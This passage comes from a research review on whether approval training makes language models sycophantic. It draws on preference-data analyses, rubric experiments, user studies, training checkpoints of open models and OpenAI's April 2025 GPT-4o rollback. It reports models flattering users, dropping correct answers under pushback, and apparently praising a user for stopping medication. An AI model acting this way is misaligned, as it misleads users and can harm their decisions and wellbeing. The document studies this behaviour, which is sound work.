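| Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

The two answers were most often equally agreeable, including in 70% of Community Alignment comparisons. Two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction in every dataset, though the graders often disagreed about individual pairs. The breakdowns by type of claim are less reliable than the totals because a group needed only more than 100 comparisons to be reported.

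Overall, raters lean toward agreeable answers. Much of that lean is harmless, since the gaps are large for valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct. The grader also marked an answer as inappropriately agreeing if it endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Preferred answers did this only about two percentage points more often than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 0.1 points more often in Community Alignment.

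Those figures are small partly because the two answers rarely differed in whether they agreed inappropriately. In pairs where exactly one did, which matter most for the reward gap, that answer won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Under the conditions given earlier, a uniform win rate of about 56% was enough to guarantee a positive gap. Pooled win rates are a rough substitute for the average log-odds that determine the gap, but they suggest that the first two datasets are near the point where training would reliably increase sycophancy and that the third is not.

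Raters also disliked unwarranted pushback. When only one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair wrongly challenged the user, that answer lost about three times out of four. This preference is reasonable, but a reward model might learn from it to penalize challenges in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar worry about datasets full of valid claims. Rewarding agreement with those claims makes sense, but it could still teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward. Sycophancy would then be a correlated response to selection for sensible behavior.

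### How the raters' task could change the answer

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two groups approached the task differently. Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators, who are taking part in a study of values, may ask whether the answer is a good one to give. The annotators' language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because the overall gap in Community Alignment was just as close to zero in the English portion alone.

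The results by conversation stakes suggest the same thing. As stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Arena voters were asking their own questions, so they may have wanted more reassurance when the stakes were higher, whereas crowdworkers playing a user had nothing at stake. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The comparison doesn't test the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in topics, users and answering models.

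The direction of the gap changed with the subject, even within one group. Among annotators in the United States, the Community Alignment gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. In Chatbot Arena, users who held an invalid belief but invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove such differences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that individual raters' quirks cancel out in a large dataset, but a bias they share does not. Their paper is about raters under prolonged stress and offers no data, but the same reasoning applies to raters who share a task. A developer who trained on Arena votes and another who trained on Community Alignment could unintentionally push their models in opposite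 directions on moral advice.

### AI judges and their rubrics

Developers also use AI judges, which score answers according to a written rubric. A developer who wants a supportive assistant might have a model write a rubric for supportiveness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this step could introduce a preference for agreement.

Researchers started with a catalog of 3,602 values that earlier research had observed in AI conversations. A model rated how likely each value was to make a judge favor sycophancy, and put more than half at moderate risk or higher. The researchers narrowed the list to 200 and asked the model what a judge who strongly prioritized each value would choose in 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic answer and one appropriate answer. For the median value, the imagined judge chose the sycophantic answer in 16 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 11 for safety.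 These results are one model's predictions about hypothetical judges, and nobody has compared them with human opinion.

The researchers chose 20 of the riskiest values for training, including supportiveness, empathy, user-centricity and social harmony. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote the rubrics from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but some still came close to requiring it. The supportiveness rubric called for rewarding answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favored answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritized its opposite, usually honest criticism or factual accuracy.

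They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, separately on each rubric. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average of eight answers to the same prompt. After 1,000 training steps, they tested every version on 3,328 prompts that pressed the model to agree with a questionable claim.

Versions trained on a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for versions trained on its opposite, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A version trained with a neutral judge did so 37.9% of the time. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The difference also grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500.

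This experiment comes close to passing the preference, dose and reversal tests. The wording of the rubrics predicted the direction of the change, more training widened the difference, and opposite rubrics moved the model in opposite directions from the neutral version. But the effect is small. Using rubrics that had the judge reward correction lowered inappropriate agreement by only one point on average, so most of this model's sycophancy was there before the rubrics influenced it.

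The researchers had also picked values that they expected to have this effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly sampled values, the effect went in both directions. Rubrics for self-expression and context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites, while those for clinical precision and realistic expectations reduced it. An AI judge therefore seems to have no fixed bias for or against agreement in this experiment, and the direction depends on the rubric. That makes AI judges easier to correct than human raters, if somebody checks the rubrics for sycophancy.

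### What users think of a flattering chatbot

Users' approval could work differently from that of raters in preference datasets, because users have a conversation about something they may care about, while raters just compare a couple of answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on users' approval, with 1,604 people in total.

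In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from Reddit, where commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that sided with either them or the commenters. In the other, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

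In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Yet those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They described it as fair or objective about as often as the other group described the critical chatbot, so the flattery could not be detected from their approval.

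The live experiment compared a validating chatbot with one instructed to find the participant's behavior unacceptable. Few people would enjoy eight rounds with the second, and a balanced adviser might have done better than either. This objection applies less to the Reddit experiment, where the critical replies followed an actual commenter's arguments and the preference for validation was about as large. But the replies in that experiment also only sided with or against the person.

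In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to the same chatbot with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%.

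After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one for a later conversation. The researchers honored one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so the choices had some consequences. Participants didn't know which version they had talked to. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

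These differences are tiny. Participants preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its older GPT-4o by a margin nearly three times as large on usefulness, and almost four times as large on whether they would choose the same chatbot again. If a developer picked between two versions by such ratings, a modest improvement in ability would outweigh a difference in flattery.

Users may have rated the more flattering chatbot lower because they noticed they were learning less from it. Talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. It also brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which most of the experts that Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had not expected. The extra flattery removed most of that moderating effect. Even so, it left people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did.

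### Why an intermediate optimum would stabilize flattery

The two user studies tested different ranges of validation. Cheng and colleagues compared harsh criticism with roughly the amount of validation that commercial assistants give, and people preferred the validation. Conlon and Schwardmann compared roughly that amount with a larger one, and people slightly preferred the smaller. Together, the results suggest that approval rises with validation up to some point and then falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be close to users' "bliss point".

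A selector that prefers a moderate level of a trait produces stabilizing selection. Suppose that validation runs from 0 to 10 and that users like 6 best. A blunt model at 3 gets better ratings by moving to 4, while a fawning model at 9 gets better ratings by moving to 8, so the same users push both models toward 6. A researcher who watched only the blunt model would see validation rise steadily with training and might wrongly expect it to keep rising past 6.

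Close to 6, a small change in either direction barely affects the ratings. Versions there could drift within a band, which would be hard to tell from having no selection. Conlon and Schwardmann measured very small differences, as one would expect near such a flat peak.

The level of sycophancy users prefer may not be an honest one. The ordinary chatbot in that experiment raised about 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and participants preferred it to the more flattering version. Stabilizing selection could therefore keep a model moderately sycophantic and push it back toward that level whenever a developer made it more candid.

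This interpretation combines two experiments that addressed different questions about different situations. Someone deciding how much to invest has a reason to want counterarguments, but may want fewer of them after a fight with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. If the optimal level of validation is much higher for personal matters, selection there would remain directional over most of the range that developers are likely to try. An experiment that gave comparable users with the same problems five or six levels of validation, which neither study did, would show whether there is an optimum and where it lies.

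### Immediate ratings, later judgments and return visits

All the human preferences described so far come from people who had just read an answer or just finished a chat. A person who hears that their business plan is sound can rate that answer long before finding out whether it was true. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button likewise records a first reaction.

People might later rate the same agreement lower. The person with the business plan might give the answer five stars at first and one star after the business fails. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like validation less once they recognize it, much as they stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. None of these studies followed up with participants weeks later, so nobody knows how often this happens or how much it changes the ratings. Many users would never find out that the advice was bad, especially if it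 concerned a quarrel they had no reason to revisit.

People don't always return to the chatbot they rate highest. Someone might consider a flattering chatbot less useful and still open it every evening. Cheng and colleagues found that people reported a stronger intention to return after sycophantic replies. Conlon and Schwardmann had people choose a chatbot for a later conversation in the same session, and demand was slightly lower for the more sycophantic one. Neither team observed whether people came back on their own over days or weeks. Developers can see that in their usage data, and some of them consider usage when deciding which version to release.

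Approval therefore doesn't always push models toward agreement. Immediate ratings push toward it more often than away from it, particularly when the judge is also the user and the model starts out blunt. This pressure can vanish or reverse when the raters have a different task, when the rubric rewards accuracy, or when the model already flatters users more than they like. The direction is unknown for later judgments and return visits.

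## Does sycophancy grow during training?

If approval training selects for agreement, a model should become more sycophantic as training continues. Where developers have saved checkpoints during training, researchers can check this by giving each one the same test. The results so far don't show a steady increase. Models are often sycophantic before approval training starts, and the training then makes some of them more so and others less.

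### The first measurements

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) measured how often models echo a user's opinions. In a typical prompt, a user called Alice introduces herself as a language researcher from California. She disagrees with the claim that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, and asks whether the model agrees with it. A model that picks "Disagree" is siding with Alice. A model that ignored its users' opinions would side with them about half the time.

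The team varied model size and the number of RLHF steps. According to the blogger nostalgebraist's 2023 post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, agreement rose steeply with model size, hardly changed with the number of RLHF steps, and was already present at zero steps. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) summarize the study the same way in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, saying that RLHF neither added nor removed the behavior. The study is therefore evidence that RLHF failed to remove this kind of sycophancy, not that RLHF caused it.

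The result puzzled nostalgebraist, because a base model only predicts text, and nothing in the prompt suggests that this assistant shares Alice's opinions. The blogger asked OpenAI's models the same kind of question. The base models sided with the user barely more than half the time (53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002), and larger ones did so no more often than smaller ones. Two later models tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

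Readers of the post tried to explain the disagreement. A coauthor of the original study asked whether the two analyses used different statistics. One might have counted the prompts where the agreeing answer was more probable, while the other averaged that answer's probability over all prompts. Nostalgebraist tried both methods and got similar results. Another reader noticed that a phrase was missing from the end of the prompt. Adding it raised davinci to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 to 52.6%. A third reader wondered whether Anthropic's "zero steps" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but the paper's wording suggested otherwise.

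Nobody in the discussion settled the question. One reader suggested that base models follow whatever pattern the prompt resembles, since people agree a lot on some websites and argue on others. If so, a base model's sycophancy score depends heavily on its pre-training text and on the wording of the test.

### Training Claude 2

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tracked three kinds of sycophancy as Anthropic optimized answers against Claude 2's reward model. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Answer sycophancy means giving less accurate answers when the user suggests a wrong one. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing a John Donne poem as if Sylvia Plath had written it.

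The researchers used best-of-N sampling on a version of Claude 1.3, with up to 32 candidate answers to each prompt. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the number of candidates grew. They then measured sycophancy throughout the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but there feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. They also argued that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out.

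Mimicry sycophancy therefore fell under one method and rose under the other, although both used the same reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, agreement under best-of-N sampling followed the sign of the reward gap. But reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so rewards on unrelated prompts could lead a model to start repeating mistakes about poems. The two experiments also started from different models, which could explain the difference.

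*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a similar split for Starling-RM, an open reward model trained only on synthetic comparisons. Best-of-N sampling with Starling-RM clearly reduced feedback sycophancy, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model slightly increased sycophancy.

### Three open model families

Most companies publish only finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Chao Péter Yang, Catherine Zehr, Pranav Bijith and Brandon Fain used three model families whose developers also released the intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. These were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) from the Allen Institute for AI, which built Tülu 3 on Meta's base model Llama 3.1.

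The team ran every checkpoint through three benchmarks:

- **Rebuttals.** The model answers a math or medical question, and the user insists on a different answer, sometimes with an invented expert credential or citation. In half of the tests, the user's claim comes before the question instead. The score is the share of correct answers that the model drops for a wrong one.
- **Opinions.** These are the questions that Perez and colleagues wrote. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, and 50% is neutral.
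- **Social sycophancy.** This benchmark comes from Cheng and colleagues. The score averages how often the model validates people asking for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance, validates Reddit posters whom the community judged to be in the wrong, and accepts the premise of a loaded statement.

The table gives the scores as percentages, with the last column showing scores after a further stage. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, this stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers that can be checked, such as solutions to math problems. For SmolLM3, the developers merged the preference-trained model with another version.

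| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
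| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Counting the direction of each change gives a second table.

| Stage | Rebuttals | Opinions | Social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up | 3 up | 6 up, 3 down |
| Preference training | 1 up, 2 down | 2 up, 1 unchanged | 1 up, 2 down | 4 up, 4 down, 1 unchanged |
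| Final stage | 2 up, 1 down | 2 up, 1 down | 2 up, 1 down | 6 up, 3 down |

Fine-tuning on example answers raised opinion and social sycophancy in all six comparisons, by 8 to 35 points, and reduced yielding to rebuttals in all three. Preference training, the approval training in these recipes, raised the score in four comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one, as might happen by chance. The rises averaged 4.2 points and the falls 3.6, for an average rise of about a quarter of a point across all nine. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

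The largest rise in sycophancy after fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that rewards correct answers. It raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate on opinion questions from 81.8% to 93.5%. The researchers don't explain why training on problems with checkable answers would make a model side with people about philosophy and politics, and the reason isn't clear from the training recipe.

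### How many independent results are there?

The nine comparisons are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because each model's three scores come from the same weights and training data, and whatever changes one score may change the others. Preference training raised all three scores for OLMo 3, none for SmolLM3, and only the opinion score for Tülu 3. This pattern looks more like three training recipes with different effects than nine independent chance results.

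The families aren't independent either. SmolLM3's preference data is a version of Tülu 3's, and both SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 used some of Tülu 3's example answers for fine-tuning. Social sycophancy rose by at least 27 points in every family, which is too much to be luck, but this isn't evidence that unrelated fine-tuning recipes would have the same effect.

The comparisons that start from a base model have a further problem, because base models often don't answer the question. On the social benchmark, a coherence check kept only 15% to 48% of their responses, depending on the model and the question set. The base scores in the table come only from those responses, and this filtering raised SmolLM3's validation rate on advice questions from 22.0% to 36.9%.

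Base models can also give nearly the same answer to every question. When Yang and colleagues asked for one-word verdicts on Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, SmolLM3's base model cleared 0.2% of them and OLMo 3's cleared 99.7%. The researchers attribute both figures to a preference for one label, so neither shows harshness or flattery.

SmolLM3 also went through mid-training, an extra stage on a smaller, more selective mix of text, before its fine-tuning. Its rebuttal score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% in mid-training and then rose to 53.4% in fine-tuning, while its opinion score rose from 71.4% to 96.1% and then fell to 91.8%. The fine-tuned model therefore yielded less to rebuttals and agreed more with opinions than the base model, but it yielded more and agreed less than the mid-training checkpoint. The mid-training checkpoint is also flawed, because it mixes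 its reasoning into its answers.

### Firmness and influence

Yao and colleagues point out that the share of changed answers depends on both how strongly a user's claim influences the model and how strongly the model favored its own answer beforehand. They measure the second as the model's lead, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to the probability of the answer the user suggests. The claim's push is how much it reduces that lead, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

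Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the user's wrong answer 20%. The right answer leads by log 3, or about 1.1, so a claim with a push of 1.5 changes the model's answer. After further training, the model might give the right answer 96% and the wrong one 1%, a lead of about 4.6, and the same claim would not change its answer. A benchmark would show less sycophancy even though the model gives the user's opinion exactly as much weight as before.

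Yao and colleagues measured both quantities on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models. Training after the base stage made the models' leads about 2 to 20 times larger. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons between sources and wordings, the later models matched their base models' direction in 196 of 200 cases.

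The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of the ones they held most firmly. This habit had already appeared after fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training.

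Both studies tested Tülu 3 and its base model, Llama 3.1, but their results for fine-tuning differ. In the table above, fine-tuning lowered yielding from 59.0% to 50.9%. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the base model gave up at most about a fifth of its answers to a bare objection, however firm, and the fine-tuned model gave up more than any other checkpoint in its line. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always name a wrong answer, and half of them come before the question, where base models already defer. The fall in all three cases may therefore depend on the style of rebuttal. In both studies, preference training, the next stage, made Tülu 3 yield less.

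### Why preference training raised yielding in OLMo 3

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of their models answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that the textbook disagrees. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. On Yang and colleagues' rebuttals, it yielded 60.5% of the time after fine-tuning, and preference training added a net 3.3 points, with an increase on math questions and a decrease on medical ones.

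The researchers traced the increase to how OLMo 3's developers made their preference data. For 125,000 of the 260,000 pairs, the developers didn't have the answers judged. They assumed that a large model's answers are better than a tiny one's, so they had Qwen3-32B write the "chosen" answer and Qwen3-0.6B write the "rejected" one. But Qwen3-32B also gives way to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

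Training on these pairs alone raised the yielding rate from 12% to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as the better ones, the rate instead fell from 12% to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The more sycophantic the chosen teacher was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become (a correlation of 0.83).

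Almost none of the training pairs show a model giving in to a user. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and only 11 pairs include a user correcting a fact. When exactly one of the two answers in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so someone who measured the reward gap on those prompts would have expected sycophancy to fall.

The rise looks like a correlated response. The recipe selected for answers typical of a larger model, and the tendency to back down also increased, even though the training pairs almost never called for it. This is a real example of the limitation described earlier, that the covariance formula covers only the prompts on which training scores answers.

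Tülu 3's yielding rate fell slightly during preference training, in which an AI judge picked the better of the answers written by a pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

### Does the training data contain sycophancy?

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. For each of 450 of the opinion questions, the researchers recorded the activations for the agreeing and disagreeing answers, then averaged the differences. This average gives a direction in the activations that should correspond to siding with the user.

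To check it, they added the direction to each model's activations while it answered 20 prompts that invited flattery, and had another model score the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. Random directions of the same size had little effect.

They then measured how far each training dataset pointed in this direction. On average, the fine-tuning data and the preference data scored about the same. But fine-tuning used 7 times as many examples for Tülu 3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning, though they say the measurements don't establish cause.

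There is reason to doubt that the direction measures sycophancy. Some of the highest-scoring datasets contain math word problems about named people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the swimming pool. Cheerful words like "glad" and "pleased" were also common in high-scoring data, so the direction may partly track a friendly tone. For Tülu 3, the base model's direction ranked the datasets in a quite different order from the final model's.

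The direction also fails to predict the effect of preference training. In all three families, the chosen answers lay further along the sycophantic direction than the rejected ones, so every family's scores should have risen. SmolLM3 had one of the largest differences, but none of its scores rose.

Counting examples is also a doubtful way to compare the stages, because a model learns differently in each. Fine-tuning trains it to imitate an answer, whereas preference training amplifies the difference between two answers. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the chosen answers alone, yielding rose less than half as much as with preference training on the same data. Yang and colleagues didn't run a causal test, which would mean retraining a model without the high-scoring datasets.

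Even if fine-tuning causes sycophancy, approval training could still contribute to it. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data comes from commercial models that had been through approval training themselves, so the example answers could pass on its effects.

### Do open recipes apply enough approval?

One could still blame approval training and argue that these recipes use very little of it. Their developers made one pass over 169,000 to 273,000 preference pairs, and the models are small. Commercial developers can optimize much harder and use ratings from their own customers.

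A single pass over OLMo 3's preference pairs raised yielding from 12% to 32%. Preference training at this scale can therefore clearly move a trait, which makes the objection about quantity weak. Heavier optimization could still have a different effect, which would be consistent with the covariance formula.

The complaint about the kind of pressure is stronger. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the chosen answers were mostly picked by an AI judge or by a rule that favored the bigger model's answer, and SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data. None of these preferences came from users rating answers about their own lives. The table is therefore informative about preference training as open developers practice it, but much less so about training on users' approval. Yang and colleagues scored one dataset of human preferences, and it pointed less in the sycophantic direction than either their fine-tuning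 data or their preference data. They call this check preliminary, and the doubts about the direction itself apply here too.

The closest evidence from a commercial developer comes from Anthropic, which found that two of three kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The reward model had learned partly from human judgments. In earlier experiments by Perez and colleagues, agreement with users' opinions hardly changed with RLHF. Stronger approval pressure might therefore raise sycophancy more often than the open recipes do, but these two results come from one company and involve different models and measures. Outsiders can't repeat the test on newer commercial models unless the companies release their intermediate checkpoints.

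### Parallel lines and dose

Preference training doesn't pass the parallel-lines test. Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both found that it made OLMo 3 yield more to pushback and Tülu 3 yield less. Yao and colleagues found the same fall in Tülu 3 and a rise in OLMo 2, OLMo 3's predecessor. Since different tests show the same direction for each recipe, the changes are probably real and not well described as random drift. The recipes seem to have selected in different directions. Fine-tuning on examples does better on the parallel-lines test, because opinion and social sycophancy rose in all three families. But those families share data, and fine-tuning doesn't select answers by approval.

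Studies also disagree on whether more training increases sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found that more RLHF steps made little difference to how often models agreed with users' opinions, while feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Blank and colleagues found the clearest dose response when they trained OLMo 3 on random samples of the Qwen pairs. Yielding rose with the number of pairs, roughly in step with how well the model had learned to prefer the chosen answers, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to match the released model. The researchers knew which teacher the selector favored and how often that teacher yielded. The number of RLHF steps doesn't show either of these things, so it is a poor guide to whether sycophancy will rise.

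## What happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In the spring of 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then explained how it had trained the model, which companies rarely do for commercial models, but it gave no measurements. Together, its explanation and journalists' later interviews with employees about that period describe both the training change and the decision to release the result.

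### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25 list better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes screenshots in which the chatbot appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming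 off their medication, and to reassure another who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation and users don't normally see.

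The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old prompt with the new one, which was a stopgap. The old prompt contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one contained instructions to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause of the sycophancy, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before the update. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the update had also installed new model weights.

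On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old model back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that Tuesday. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On Friday, May 2, it published a longer and more technical account.

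The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't explain what the primary signal was. It also said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called all of this an early assessment.

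Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspected that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy, and Lambert made the same guess in his newsletter. The ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people give it both to answers that are right and to answers that are pleasant.

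OpenAI's two explanations aren't quite consistent about whether the thumbs data was new to training. OpenAI first described it as something it already used to teach its models, then as an additional signal introduced in the April update. Willison was surprised that the update seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings as a reward, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps the company had previously used them less directly.

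OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' approval before the April update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe a method that employees called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on a distilled version of their choices. The April update therefore added a second kind of approval to a model that OpenAI had already trained heavily on the first.

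### How two changes can reverse a reward gap

The covariance formula helps explain how several acceptable changes could add up to a bad one. Suppose that a developer trains on the weighted sum of two reward signals. The primary signal scores agreeing answers 1 point lower than corrections, and the thumbs signal scores them 1 point higher. The combined reward gap is then

reward gap = (weight of thumbs signal × 1) − (weight of primary signal × 1)

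As in the earlier worked example, suppose the base model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, answers of the same kind get the same reward, and the optimization pressure β is 1.

| Training recipe | Primary weight | Thumbs weight | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 13.6% |
| Add the thumbs signal | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 24.1% |
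| Weaken the primary signal | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 20.6% |
| Make both changes | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 34.4% |

Either change alone leaves the gap negative, so training still reduces agreement from its starting level of 30%. With both changes, the gap becomes positive and training increases agreement. The thumbs signal has the same weight in the second and fourth rows, so whether it makes the gap positive depends on how strong the opposing signal is.

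These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor its reward gaps. It also didn't say how the other changes weakened the primary reward signal. One possibility is that new training data contained more prompts on which that signal gave nearly the same score to agreeing with the user and correcting them.

Testing each change separately for sycophancy could still have caught the problem in this example, because agreement rises from 13.6% to 24.1% with the first change alone and to 20.6% with the second alone. Without a sycophancy test, a developer would see only that each change had improved whatever the existing tests measured.

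### Why OpenAI released it

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They picked a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested those on some users. A version that employees called HH did best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure of success at the company.

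OpenAI wrote that HH's results in the automated tests also generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they didn't make up for the lack of a sycophancy test.

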